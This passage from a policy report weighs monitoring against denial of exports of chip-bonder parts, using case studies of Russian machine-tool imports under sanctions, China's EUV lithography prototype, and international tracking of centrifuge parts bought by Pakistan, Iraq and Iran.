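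There is still a good case for denial where no substitute is likely for years. If a state can't build hybrid bonders without foreign encoders that measure six directions of movement, refusing to sell it the encoders stops it from building the machines. Monitoring would only reveal the purchase, and a determined government might carry on after being caught. Denial also doesn't require China's consent, whereas monitoring depends heavily on access to Chinese factories.

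For ordinary encoders, motors and heaters, monitoring exports looks more promising than denying them, though the parts' many other uses make both difficult. Governments could require a licence but normally grant it, on condition that the buyer reports which machine receives the part and lets someone check. This would work only if buyers found it less trouble than switching to a Chinese supplier. Too many forms or long delays would push them to switch, as a ban would, though more slowly.

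To allow this, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need to put bonder parts under its looser rule for chips, which permits tracked sales, instead of its rule for equipment. Members would also have to decide what to do about existing bans, because a Chinese bonder maker that has spent several years replacing its British encoders has little reason to buy them again so that inspectors can count them.

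## Russian machine tools and a Chinese lithography prototype built with foreign parts

Russia and China have both built machines that other countries refused to sell them, and both used foreign parts. Since 2022, Russian factories have assembled more of their own machine tools, mostly around imported electronics. A Chinese team has built a prototype EUV lithography machine using components from older machines. Investigators have documented the Russian trade in detail, but usually after the machines had reached arms factories. The Chinese prototype existed for months before the public learned of it, and it has not yet made a working chip.

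### Controllers, encoders and bearings

Machine tools cut metal into shape. Most modern ones use computer numerical control (CNC), in which a controller turns a program into movements. Like bonders, they have motors, encoders and guides. They also have a spindle, which rotates the cutter or the workpiece, and usually ball screws, which move the axes.

Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia imported 70 to 90 percent of its CNC machines and 80 to 95 percent of their original components. Moiseienko's *The Billion-Dollar Supply Chain Behind Russia’s Weapons-Making Machines* reports these figures from an analysis of customs data by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine. Russia had been trying to reduce this dependence for years. Its annual output of CNC turning and machining centres rose from 147 in 2013 to 1,022 in 2021, according to *War Machine* (2024), an investigation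 by the Washington research group C4ADS.

Russian-made machines have gained market share since the invasion. Aris (2026) reports in *Russia's machine and tool production growing fast on innovation forced by sanctions* that domestic makers now have 34 percent of the Russian market, compared with 12 to 15 percent five years ago. But Sharipov and Brunova (2025), at the State University of Management in Moscow, cite an estimate that up to 40 percent of machines sold as Russian are relabeled Chinese models. If both figures are right and count machines in the same way, genuinely Russian machines could have as little as about 20 percent of the market. The 40 percent estimate comes from one company's web page, so it could easily be wrong.

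Most of the new machines are also simple. Sharipov and Brunova found that about four fifths of the recent growth in output came from basic lathes and milling machines without CNC. Advanced types, such as five-axis machines, made up only about 5 percent of production. Litnarovych reports in *Russia Talks Self-Reliance* that 98.3 percent of the 693,000 machine tools bought in Russia in 2024 were foreign. That count probably includes many cheap workshop machines, so it doesn't contradict a 34 percent Russian share by value.

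The machine tools that Russia does build still need foreign parts. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russian Industry Imitates Import Substitution, Degrading Technologically* (2026) puts the domestic share of a Russian machine tool at 70 percent, but dependence on imported control systems and sensors at 80 to 95 percent. The agency works for a country at war with Russia and doesn't explain how it measured either figure. But the Russian researchers Sharipov and Brunova also write that Russian makers depend on foreign processors and controllers, and that they have lost their usual supplies of ball screws and precision bearings.

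Encoders are a more surprising case, because Russia has made its own for decades. СКБ ИС (2022), a St Petersburg company, says it was set up in 1988 to replace encoders from HEIDENHAIN and the Yugoslav firm Iskra. It sells more than 600 products and exports over 30 percent of its output. Its encoders have the same mounting dimensions, signals and power supply as foreign ones, so a machine builder could swap them in without much redesign. The company's article gives no accuracy figures for its linear encoders. One new rotary model has an error of ±30 arcseconds, or about 15 micrometres at 100 millimetres from the axis, but it is built for harsh conditions and the company also makes more precise ones.

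The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, nevertheless reports that Russia does not mass-produce the sensors, controllers or drives that CNC machines need. The St Petersburg firm may make too few encoders, or machine builders may prefer foreign ones. Either way, a country that imports many encoders may still make some. A secret bonder programme needs about a thousand readheads, and a small domestic firm might be able to make that many even if it couldn't supply a national machine-tool industry.

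Figures for imported spindles and guides are hard to find, so the best evidence is about bearings, which both parts often use. Russian-made bearings have about 23 percent of Russia's bearing market, and The Insider found that dealers also relabel Chinese bearings as Russian. Russian bearings have a poor reputation, but a bonder needs much less from its bearings than a machine tool does, because it presses fairly gently and doesn't cut steel.

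### The size of the trade

Russian imports of machine tools rose after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia imported 3,000 machine tools in 2021, 6,000 in 2022 and 9,000 CNC machines in the first half of 2023, according to the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch. This was partly because Ukraine's allies were slow to act. The Economic Security Council of Ukraine's *Third-best option* (2024) notes that the sanctions coalition did not focus on CNC machines during the first year of the war.

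The table shows how much estimates of the trade's value vary.

| Source | Goods counted | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Insider | All industrial equipment | 2021 | Over $9 billion |
| The Insider | All industrial equipment | 2023 | Over $11 billion |
| The Insider | All industrial equipment | 2024 | $7.7 billion |
| Moiseienko | Machine tools | January 2023 to July 2024 | Over $4 billion |
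| Moiseienko | Components for CNC machines | January 2023 to July 2024 | Over $12.8 billion |
| IStories | CNC machines and components | 2023 | At least 6.4 billion roubles (about $75 million) |

The Insider's figures come from *Tightening loopholes*. The outlet puts the fall in 2024 at roughly 50 percent, but its own totals imply 30 percent. Those totals also come to about $15.5 billion for the 19 months that Moiseienko covers. Moiseienko's total for CNC machines, components and consumables alone is $18.2 billion, so the two analyses must have sorted the goods differently. IStories' *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (2024) started from a list of manufacturers whose machines were already known to be in missile plants, which probably explains its much lower figure.

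All three analyses used customs data, and the analysts had no reason to play down the trade. Their estimates of a major industry's imports still differed by a factor of more than a hundred, so customs totals are unlikely to reveal the parts for fifty bonders. An inspector would need buyers' names and the parts' model numbers.

Moiseienko's figures suggest that Russia spent over three times as much on components as on machines. Arms factories need new machines to expand capacity and components to keep existing machines running. A bonder programme would also need replacement heaters, but its encoders and cameras should last for years.

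China's share of Russia's foreign machine tools rose from 20 percent before the invasion to 62 percent at the end of 2022, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russian Machine Tool Industry* (2025), and its share of the Russian market reached 71 percent in 2024. UNITED24 Media, citing data from the Economic Security Council, reports that China supplied $2.6 billion of machines, Taiwan $371 million and South Korea $228 million. China also made almost half of the components by value, and Switzerland supplied over 20 percent.

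### Western controllers in Chinese machines

Many of the Chinese machines have Western or Japanese controllers. Steblivskyi and Liemienov describe the trade in *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia*. Siemens of Germany or Fanuc of Japan legally sells a controller to a Chinese machine-tool maker. The Chinese firm installs it in a lathe, which then counts as a Chinese product, and a Russian distributor imports the lathe. China has not joined the sanctions, so the sale to Russia breaks no Chinese law.

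The Russian distributor Promoil sold such machines under the names SOLEX and STANZA, which barely appear outside Russian-language websites. In 2024 it published video interviews with customers for its 25th anniversary. Some of the machines in the videos still had their original logos, covered with paper or blurred. Steblivskyi and Liemienov compared models and identified the real makers as Neway and Taikan of China and Akira Seiki of Taiwan. Most of the machines had Fanuc controllers, and two had Siemens controllers. The United States sanctioned Promoil in 2023, but its profit that year rose sixfold to 2 billion roubles.

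Another distributor, Pumori, warned a customer in August 2025 that it might change the names of machines in shipping documents to mislead export-control officials. A monitoring system that relied on product descriptions would miss those machines.

Siemens told Steblivskyi and Liemienov that it had not delivered sanctioned goods to Russia and had no direct dealings with the maker of the Taikan machines, but it acknowledged that it could not always rule out its products reaching Russia without its knowledge. A controller is a large, expensive unit with its own software, and a machine needs only one. If Siemens can lose track of its controllers, an encoder maker will probably find it even harder to track a readhead that passes through a stage maker and a bonder maker.

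Russia is now trying to replace the controllers. Firms in the air-defence group Almaz-Antey are developing substitutes for modules in one Siemens model. In May 2026 a former DMG Mori plant in Ulyanovsk exhibited copies of two of the German-Japanese company's machines, fitted with Russian controllers. One of Promoil's customers said they were staying with Fanuc because more people know how to use it.

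### The high-priority list

The European Union, the United States, Britain and Japan keep a Common High Priority List of goods that Russia's arms industry especially needs and that exporters may not send to Russia. Its fifty customs categories include electronic components, bearings and navigation instruments. Five cover CNC machine tools and their spare parts, according to StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025). The list has included machine tools only since February 2024, two years after the invasion of Ukraine, according to S&P Global.

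Customs officers can use the list without deciding whether each part was specially designed for a weapon factory. But a broad category of spare parts covers both precision spindles and sheet-metal covers. The list also does little to stop a controller from entering Russia inside a Chinese lathe. UNITED24 Media reports a proposal to ban Western components from entering Russia inside products made in third countries. American law already restricts some foreign-made goods in this way, as the previous section described.

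The listing had no obvious effect on machine tools in its first year. The Insider found that Russian imports of most industrial goods through China fell in 2024, but imports of Western, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese metalworking machines rose. The Japanese brand Tsugami led these shipments, which had grown about 150-fold since 2021. The shipments might have grown even faster without the listing, so this is only weak evidence that the listing failed.

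### Brokers and used machines

When manufacturers stopped selling directly, Russian buyers turned to brokers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong and China. The German toolmaker Gühring announced in May 2022 that it was leaving Russia. Between then and July 2023, its former Moscow branch received at least 979 shipments containing Gühring products from a group of Turkish companies. Gühring told C4ADS that it no longer controlled the branch and that the Russian government would not let it sell its stake.

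C4ADS compared Turkish and Russian customs records to see where the goods came from. On 5 May 2023 Gühring sent five shipments of Czech-made drill bits, tool holders and boring heads to its Turkish subsidiary. Two days later the Moscow company imported five shipments of similar Czech-made goods from one of the Turkish brokers. C4ADS didn't prove that these were the same goods, but it found other pairs of shipments with similar timing.

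Other buyers got machines from a second-hand dealer. A Hong Kong company, Silver Technology, helped a Moscow distributor obtain South Korean machines, some of them through two South Korean resellers of used equipment. Dealers and auctions sell used CNC machines openly. The manufacturer may know who bought a machine new, but it has no part in the resale and may never learn of it.

Small goods leave many customs records of low value. NV's *German equipment reached Russia despite EU ban* reports that customs data for 2024 and 2025 contained 161 records of products from Mahr, a German maker of measuring instruments, worth €2.2 million, or about €14,000 a record. Spinner machine tools appeared in only 16 records but were worth €6.8 million. Encoder records would look more like those for Mahr instruments than those for machine tools.

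All these investigations depend on buyers declaring their imports. C4ADS says its method cannot find smuggled goods, and The Insider suspects that traders now carry some electronic and optical components into Russia without declaring them. Imports may therefore have fallen less than the records suggest.

### Warning and delay in Russia

Investigators have been good at finding machines that are already in use. Tooze's *Chartbook 270* describes how the research firm Rhodus Intelligence traced the equipment of 28 missile producers. The firm identified machines in the background of television reports and read job advertisements to see which models operators had to know. Ukraine's military intelligence agency has since identified about 1,400 Western machines at more than 160 arms plants.

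StateWatch estimates that over 80 percent of those 1,400 machines arrived before the invasion. That share may be too high, because the estimate relies partly on dated videos and public contracts, and arms plants have had good reason to publish less since 2022. But Kyiv Post reports that the same agency identified 1,158 machines imported in 2024 alone. If both articles describe the same kinds of machine, they can't both be right. Either way, the agency was identifying machines already making weapons.

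Customs records might have given earlier warning of Russia's invasion, though nobody could have predicted it from the machine orders alone. Analysts at Tools of War, a database of shipments to Russia, later mapped imports from 2017 to 2021 and found hundreds of metalworking machines going to the defence industry. StateWatch sees this as clear evidence of preparation for war. But Russia's civilian factories were also buying foreign machines, and manufacturers often assumed that their machines would make car parts or household appliances. A government watching bonder parts would have the same trouble interpreting orders unless it knew how many parts a normal packaging industry would buy.

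The restrictions probably made foreign parts slower and more expensive to get. In a survey cited by The Insider, bearing users said sanctions had raised the price of Western bearings 2.5 times on average and lengthened delivery to six to nine months. The only such survey The Insider names dates from 2017, so the answers may describe sanctions from before the invasion. Sharipov and Brunova describe a plant in Tatarstan that nearly stopped production in 2022 when it lost German parts for milling machines. Engineers took eight months to build a replacement control system from Russian software and Arduino, a cheap electronics platform popular with hobbyists. The story comes from the same company web page as the relabelling estimate and includes no accuracy figures. If true, it suggests a delay of months for a fairly simple machine.

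C4ADS suggests that supply problems may also have hurt a missile-launcher manufacturer, which sued Gühring's former Moscow branch for breaching two contracts. The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well, because the goods were due by 5 June 2023 and the branch kept receiving Gühring products from its Turkish suppliers until 15 August.

There are no direct measurements of how much precision Russian machine tools lost. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine says Russian manufacturers adapted by accepting lower quality and efficiency, and that more of them reported worse products in 2026. The service's *russia Has Officially Failed Its Plan for Technological Independence* (2026) cites a survey by a Russian business association in which 45 percent of companies reported high demand for Russian-made equipment and another 7 percent called the need critical. Those answers are evidence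 of shortages, but they don't measure lost precision. Russia's arms industry was running at a record 84 percent of capacity in 2024, according to the Economic Security Council. Monitoring mostly documented the trade, and the restrictions probably raised costs without stopping production.

Russia also had a much larger industrial neighbour willing to sell to it, which China would lack under a similar embargo. China would have to rely more on its own factories, stockpiles and brokers. But it starts from a much stronger position than Russia did, because it already makes the industrial cameras, magnets and ceramics that a bonder needs.

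### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine was built by former ASML engineers and fills a factory floor, according to the summary reproduced by the blog *Highest High Tech* (2025). The United States had prevented China from buying such a machine new.

People close to the project told Reuters that China was able to build the prototype because parts from older ASML machines were available on secondary markets, according to a copy of the article on the industry forum SemiWiki. TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* adds that the buyers used middlemen. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, a much weaker source, published a more detailed account that mentions auctions, parts linked to the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, and about 100 recent graduates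 who took part in the reverse-engineering.

The machine could produce EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Its greatest known weakness was its optics. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to focus it with extremely accurate mirrors, which the German firm Carl Zeiss makes for ASML. Chinese institutes were developing their own mirrors. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but the people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Analysts had expected China to need about a decade to catch up.

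The trade in parts did not alert the public to the prototype. Reuters described it many months after it was finished, relying on people who knew about the project. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier, perhaps from purchases of parts, but there is no public evidence of that. The middlemen would have made it hard for a seller to recognise the real buyer.

Controls on new parts probably caused delay. If the estimates are right, three to five years or more will pass between the first EUV light and the first working chips, and the missing optics are one of the main reasons. Some of that time would have been needed even without the controls, because ASML also took many years to turn its early prototypes into commercial machines. Second-hand parts probably shortened the earlier stages by giving the engineers working examples to use and copy.

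### Progress since December 2025

The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). China has made more progress with immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that focuses light through a layer of water. Reuters reported in July that China had begun producing its own. The target is five a year, compared with ASML's 130.

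In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports the company's claim that 90 percent of the source is Chinese and puts mass production three to five years away. The other 10 percent could still include the most important part. Commercial EUV machines use sources of 250 watts or more. With the same optics, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long as a 250-watt source to expose each wafer. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, is similarly cautious about recent Chinese announcements.

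*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) initially estimates that China will produce immersion DUV machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. It bases these dates on ASML's history, then considers reasons to adjust them. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, so copying its machines would also require copying its supply chain. The forecast is about commercial production, so a few DUV machines in 2026 or a handful of EUV test chips in 2030 would be consistent with it.

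### Salvaging parts for a bonder

Second-hand parts would be much more useful to a bonder programme than to the EUV project. Old lithography machines can supply only some of the parts an EUV machine needs, and a single working machine takes years to develop. A thermocompression bonder is far simpler, and many of its parts are already in older packaging machines. Some packaging machines have up to twenty encoder readheads, so fifty such machines could provide the thousand readheads needed for fifty bonders. The same machines would also provide motors, guides and cameras.

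The builder might be able to convert the old machines without taking them apart. It could keep the granite base and the moving axes, with their scales attached, and fit a heated bond head and new software. Worn rails and cables would need replacing, and calibration could correct some of the remaining errors. The heater is the worst part to buy used, because every bond wears it and the buyer can't easily tell how many bonds it has left. Salvage would therefore weaken monitoring of encoders and motors more than monitoring of heaters.

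An old thermocompression bonder would be even more useful to a secret programme, which could use machines that are a generation behind. Memory makers will have surplus bonders as they switch to models for wider stacks. Under an agreement, the original sale would be on record, but the record would be of little use if the machine later went to a scrap dealer and inspectors didn't check what happened to it.

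Inspectors could require owners to report every resale and to present each machine for inspection before scrapping it. This is practical for HBM bonders because makers probably sell only a few hundred a year. It would be much harder for ordinary die bonders and circuit-board machines, which are far more common and contain many of the same parts.

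## Monitoring of centrifuge parts in Pakistan, Iraq and Iran

Governments have watched the trade in uranium-enrichment parts since the 1970s. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need slightly enriched uranium, while uranium bombs need highly enriched uranium. Countries usually enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, which hardly any will sell to a state that might want a bomb. Pakistan, Iraq and Iran therefore bought parts and tried to build their own centrifuges. Foreign governments had no right to inspect Pakistan's enrichment plant, but they had very broad inspection rights in Iraq and negotiated ones in Iran.

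### A supplier's warning

In late 1976 a West German firm acting for a government weapons factory in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, asked a small British company, Emerson Electric Industrial Controls, about inverters. These devices control the speed of electric motors by changing the frequency of the current. Emerson's managing director, E. S. Harris, thought the inverters were for centrifuges and contacted British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which alerted the Department of Energy. According to Craig (2014), in *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia*, this was the British government's first sign that Pakistan was trying to enrich uranium.

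Harris probably recognised the purpose because BNFL, which ran centrifuges, had bought similar inverters from Emerson. After seeing the specifications, BNFL told officials that the inverters could only be for a centrifuge. A defence official still thought the affair might be "wholly innocent", and an energy official worried about looking silly if the inverters turned out to be for a paper mill. In January 1977 an employee at a Dutch enrichment plant reported that Pakistan had also requested ten kilograms of the uranium compound used in enrichment and was buying valves that could withstand it, neither of which a paper mill would need.

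Britain had no legal way to stop the sale because its export law did not cover "grey area" items, the ordinary industrial goods that nuclear plants also used. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed by exporting countries, had a "trigger list" of goods that a buyer could have only under international safeguards, but it did not include these items either. According to the archive summary *Pages 37-38 from FCO 372113* (2023), the group knew that nuclear plants used them but left them off the list because each seemed less significant and had other uses.

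Officials asked West Germany whether its rules covered the order and waited nine months for an answer. In September 1977 they concluded that they had very poor grounds for blocking the export. The Ministry of Defence estimated in October that the inverters could support a plant making enough uranium for ten or more weapons a year, and advised stopping them if possible. Craig judges that this advice came too late. The order had been detected while there was still time to act, but its detection caused no delay.

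### The second order

In March 1978 Harris reported a new enquiry worth £2 million. The resulting contract was for 12 large inverters at £1.25 million, according to a press report summarised in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023). The buyers said the inverters were for a textile mill. Kit Burdess, a British diplomat in Islamabad, knew the factory and pointed out that it could not spin cloth. He needed only the name of the site and some local knowledge to find the flaw in the buyers' story, not any special right of inspection.

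The British evidence was largely a purchase and expert opinion about it, and American officials wanted more. Locke (1978), in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, told a State Department colleague that the department had no information about Pakistani work on centrifuges. American officials were concentrating on a plant that France had agreed to supply, which would have given Pakistan plutonium, another bomb material.

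The Labour MP Frank Allaun made the issue public by asking about the sales in Parliament. The trade secretary replied that Emerson had not needed a licence because the goods were not on the control list, according to Hansard (1978), the parliamentary record. Britain brought inverters under control on 9 November 1978, nearly two years after Harris's first warning. In July 1979, Allaun told Parliament that a third of the second order had already gone to Pakistan by that date, and that the rest was finished but still in the factory. The minister's reply in Hansard (1979) neither confirmed nor denied this.

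Ministers then extended the controls to the parts and sub-assemblies of inverters, according to another answer in Hansard (1979). This was sensible, because in July 1980 two officials from Pakistan's atomic energy commission took a list of inverter parts to Montreal. Two small electrical firms bought the parts from the manufacturers, according to Canadian court papers described by DNA India. The buyers had been refused centrifuges and then inverters, so they now wanted the parts of inverters. At each step, the goods they sought were more like those any electronics firm might order.

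Emerson went back to the government in 1980 to report another possible Pakistani order and explained how much money it had lost on the last one, according to *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023). The British effort depended heavily on a supplier that kept reporting its own customers. Emerson had nevertheless complained in 1978, when its personnel manager told the *Guardian* that there was "nothing magic" about the inverters and that Swindon should have the business rather than anyone else.

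### Closing the other routes

Britain had good reason to expect Pakistan to look elsewhere for inverters. Officials identified at least fifteen countries that could make them or might be able to, including France, Switzerland, Brazil and the Soviet Union. In October 1978 the Foreign Office began asking other suppliers to adopt similar controls. The State Department's *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan* (1978) summarises the British view that Pakistan's "piecemeal" purchases were for a plant to make weapons-grade uranium. Britain decided not to approach the Soviet Union because it doubted that Moscow cared more about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons than about its relations with Pakistan.

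The United States sent its own warning to 12 governments that November. By August 1981 it had made about 300 formal protests or requests over sales to Pakistan, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011). By then, intelligence staff were in daily contact with the diplomats who wrote these messages. American officials had to approach West Germany several times before it stopped exports of inverters and some other goods.

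British officials left some items off their lists of centrifuge materials and components to avoid revealing design secrets, according to *Pages 42-50 from FCO 96959* (2023). A published list of critical bonder parts would also reveal some design secrets, but fewer, because engineers can learn most of what is in a bonder by taking one apart.

International lists changed slowly. In January 1984, more than seven years after the first inverter enquiry, several governments, including those of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, sent letters to clarify the parts of the trigger list that dealt with centrifuges (IAEA 1984). The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not agree on a separate list of dual-use goods until 1992, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had bought.

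### How much did Pakistan lose?

Emerson and the government disagreed about whether refusing inverters would achieve anything. *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) sets out the company's case that Pakistan already had similar inverters, engineers trained to repair them and enough information for an ordinary electronics firm to make more. Emerson had reason to say this because it wanted to keep the contract. According to a British note summarised in *Page 86 from FCO 372113* (2023), Pakistan could learn to make inverters, but this would take much longer than buying them.

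The campaign caused trouble for the buyers. In 1980 Canadian authorities intercepted a complaint from Islamabad to a Montreal supplier. "All the suppliers ...", it said, according to a 1981 newspaper report in Papers Past, and the writer added that they would have to find other channels. Williamson's *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan* (1981) lists shipments from France, West Germany, Norway and Switzerland that the protests had prevented. Williamson considered the campaign relatively successful against enrichment, although 1,000 centrifuge parts from France had got through. One aim was to make Pakistan manufacture things itself, because its engineering was weak. Williamson worked for the American arms control agency, which helped run the campaign and so had an interest in its success.

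None of this shows how long Pakistan was delayed, because nobody knows how fast it would have gone with free access to suppliers. The CIA warned in December 1978 that Pakistan might still get the main parts it was missing. By the middle of 1979, according to Craig, Britain and the United States no longer expected to prevent a Pakistani bomb and were seeking a promise not to test one. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It apparently still wants foreign parts. In 2025 Global News reported American allegations that a businessman in Canada had supplied US goods to organisations linked to Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes.

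Pakistan had not joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had no duty to declare its purchases or admit inspectors to the enrichment plant. An Australian and a French diplomat visited Kahuta, near Rawalpindi, in late 1978 and saw a "frenzy" of construction, but they couldn't count inverters from outside.

### Two notices for every sale to Iraq

Iraq had to accept far more intrusive monitoring after the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council had ordered it to give up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and wanted to know if Iraq started buying the means to rebuild them. United Nations (1995) sets out a plan for monitoring sales to Iraq. The Council approved the plan unanimously on 27 March 1996 in Resolution 1051, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996). It acted under Chapter VII of the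 UN Charter, so it could bind exporting countries as well as Iraq.

The UN Security Council's resolution required both Iraq and the exporting government to report each sale of a listed item to a joint unit at UN headquarters. The exporting government would notify the unit before the sale and pass on information from the exporter. The unit's staff came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Special Commission, which ran the other weapons inspections. Iraq had to start reporting its imports within sixty days of the resolution, and other states would start once the heads of the UN and the IAEA were satisfied with the preparations. The sanctions committee still decided on requests to sell listed goods to Iraq, so the notices added monitoring to a system that could already block sales.

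Two notices of the same sale are much more useful than one because inspectors can compare them. If an exporter reported a sale and Iraq didn't, inspectors would have reason to think Iraq was hiding something. If only Iraq reported it, inspectors could question the exporting government. A smuggled item might produce no notice, so inspectors also had to visit factories to check whether items had reached the places named in the notices and whether the factories contained anything unreported. Iraq had to declare the equipment at its sites, and the Special Commission tagged some machines and watched some sites with cameras.

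Published totals for the notices are hard to find, so it isn't clear how much governments used the system. There was also little time to test it, because inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. During those four years, nobody could check the paperwork against the factories.

Later findings were mixed. In January 2003 the UN's chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had imported 380 rocket engines in recent years despite the sanctions. Inspectors learned of the engines only after they arrived. Evidently a notification system can't record a sale that both buyer and seller conceal. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme after 1991. Monitoring may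 have helped discourage one, but Iraq was also under sanctions and the threat of attack, and the finding doesn't show how much each contributed.

### American pressure sensors in Iran

Iran bought some of its parts through China. The best-documented purchases are of pressure transducers, which turn gas pressure into an electrical signal. They came from MKS Instruments in Massachusetts, which also sells the HybrYX air-bearing stage described earlier. The transducers have ordinary commercial uses, but American law bars their export to Iran.

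A Chinese citizen, Sihai Cheng, arranged the sales from at least 2009 to 2012. According to Iran Times, the sensors went to dummy companies in China, which sent them on to Eyvaz, a manufacturer in Tehran. The Justice Department refers to hundreds of sensors, while ICE's *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods* gives nearly 2,000. A prosecutors' statement reposted on a forum as *Chinese national gets 9 years for smuggling nuclear materials to Iran* counts 1,185 between 2009 and 2011. Even 1,185 is more than the thousand encoder readheads needed for fifty bonders. The sensors were already subject to export controls, so they were harder for Cheng's network to obtain than ordinary encoders would be.

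Prosecutors pointed to photographs of President Ahmadinejad visiting the Natanz enrichment plant, which showed MKS sensors attached to centrifuges. If the photographs are from his well-publicised visit in April 2008, the sensors reached Iran before Cheng's first known shipments, so other suppliers must have been involved. It isn't clear what first led investigators to Cheng.

In 2012, American prosecutors separately charged a sales manager at MKS's Shanghai subsidiary with helping to obtain export licences by naming false users, and the manager later pleaded guilty. The licence records in that case helped hide the fraud, because they made the shipments look legitimate. Visits to the factories named on the licences might have exposed it much earlier.

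Prosecutors indicted Cheng in 2013, and British police arrested Cheng in February 2014 while Cheng was visiting Britain, according to the Justice Department. Cheng pleaded guilty in December 2015 and received a nine-year sentence on 27 January 2016, a date recorded in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges*. ICE called it the longest American sentence ever for export violations. But the United States had no power to make arrests in China or Iran, and it dropped the charges against Cheng's Iranian partner in a prisoner exchange that January, according to the Export Practitioner's *Chinese National Sent to Prison for Iran Exports* (2016).

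The case is good evidence that investigators can reconstruct a trade in small parts, but it offers little evidence that they can stop one in time. When Cheng sent the first four shipments in 2009, Iran was secretly building a second enrichment plant at Fordow. Western leaders revealed the plant that September, and no public evidence indicates that the sensors led them to it.

### The procurement channel

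The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran a legal way to buy nuclear-related goods. A government that wanted to allow such a sale sent a proposal to the Security Council, and a working group from the countries in the deal recommended whether to approve it. The exporting country also needed the right to check where and how Iran used the item. Iran had agreed to this in return for relief from sanctions.

Few governments used the channel. The table gives figures from United Nations (2017), United Nations (2018) and a third United Nations report, which appears to cover the next six months.

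| Report | Proposals reviewed | Countries proposing | Recommended for approval | Withdrawn | Still under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2018 | 13 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Following report | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The working group recommended refusing one of the three proposals left over from 2018, and the governments concerned withdrew the other two. Adding up the rows wouldn't give a reliable total, because a report may include proposals left over from an earlier report.

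The working group met seven times in each of the first two periods, so it considered fewer than two proposals per meeting. That allowed careful review, but common parts would be hard to review as carefully. If Chinese packaging firms together placed one encoder order a week, they would generate 26 cases in six months, twice the number in the 2018 report.

The low numbers don't show whether Iran was buying little or buying elsewhere. Many firms also avoided Iran for fear of American sanctions. The channel's main advantage was legal. Investigators who found a listed part in Iran only had to show that nobody had approved the sale, whereas without the channel they might have had to prove that the part was for a forbidden purpose.

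The working group was still reporting in May 2025, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025). Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions that September. In their view this ended the arrangement, but Russia and China disagreed.

### Declarations under the Additional Protocol

Many countries also report some equipment sales directly to the IAEA. Its older safeguards agreements mostly tracked nuclear material, so inspectors had little chance of finding a secret plant before material arrived there. After discovering Iraq's programme, the agency drew up a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that adopts the full version must report every three months on its exports of listed equipment, including the quantity, the date and the intended location. The IAEA can then ask the importing country to confirm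 the details.

The full protocol also requires countries to declare where they make certain centrifuge parts. This matters for any attempt to copy the system, because export reports alone become less useful as a country learns to make its own parts. Inspectors can visit declared sites to check for undeclared activities, usually with 24 hours' notice. The declarations give inspectors something to compare with what they find, but don't by themselves delay shipments.

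Countries can accept less than the full Additional Protocol. India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has a version with its own annex of equipment to report. IAEA (2014) compares the articles of India's version with those of the model. Pakistan has no Additional Protocol. Iran applied one voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, then stopped. A system that relies on consent can therefore lose access just when other governments are most suspicious.

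The annex also covers only equipment specially designed or prepared for nuclear use, along with some materials, so a general-purpose pressure sensor would probably not be on it. Even if every country had reported honestly under the protocol, the declarations would probably not have included Cheng's shipments.

### Why bonder parts are harder to watch

Centrifuge parts are easier to recognise than most bonder parts. A centrifuge plant handles a corrosive uranium compound, so its valves and sensors often need unusual materials, which a bonder's motors and cameras don't. Few organisations enrich uranium, and suppliers often know them all, as Emerson knew BNFL, so they can more reasonably suspect a new customer of smuggling than an encoder maker can.

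The number of parts needed also differs. A centrifuge plant contains thousands of nearly identical machines, and its builders may need to keep buying parts for years, which gives investigators several chances to notice the purchases. A bonder builder could buy all its encoders at once, so only its heater purchases would give investigators similar chances.

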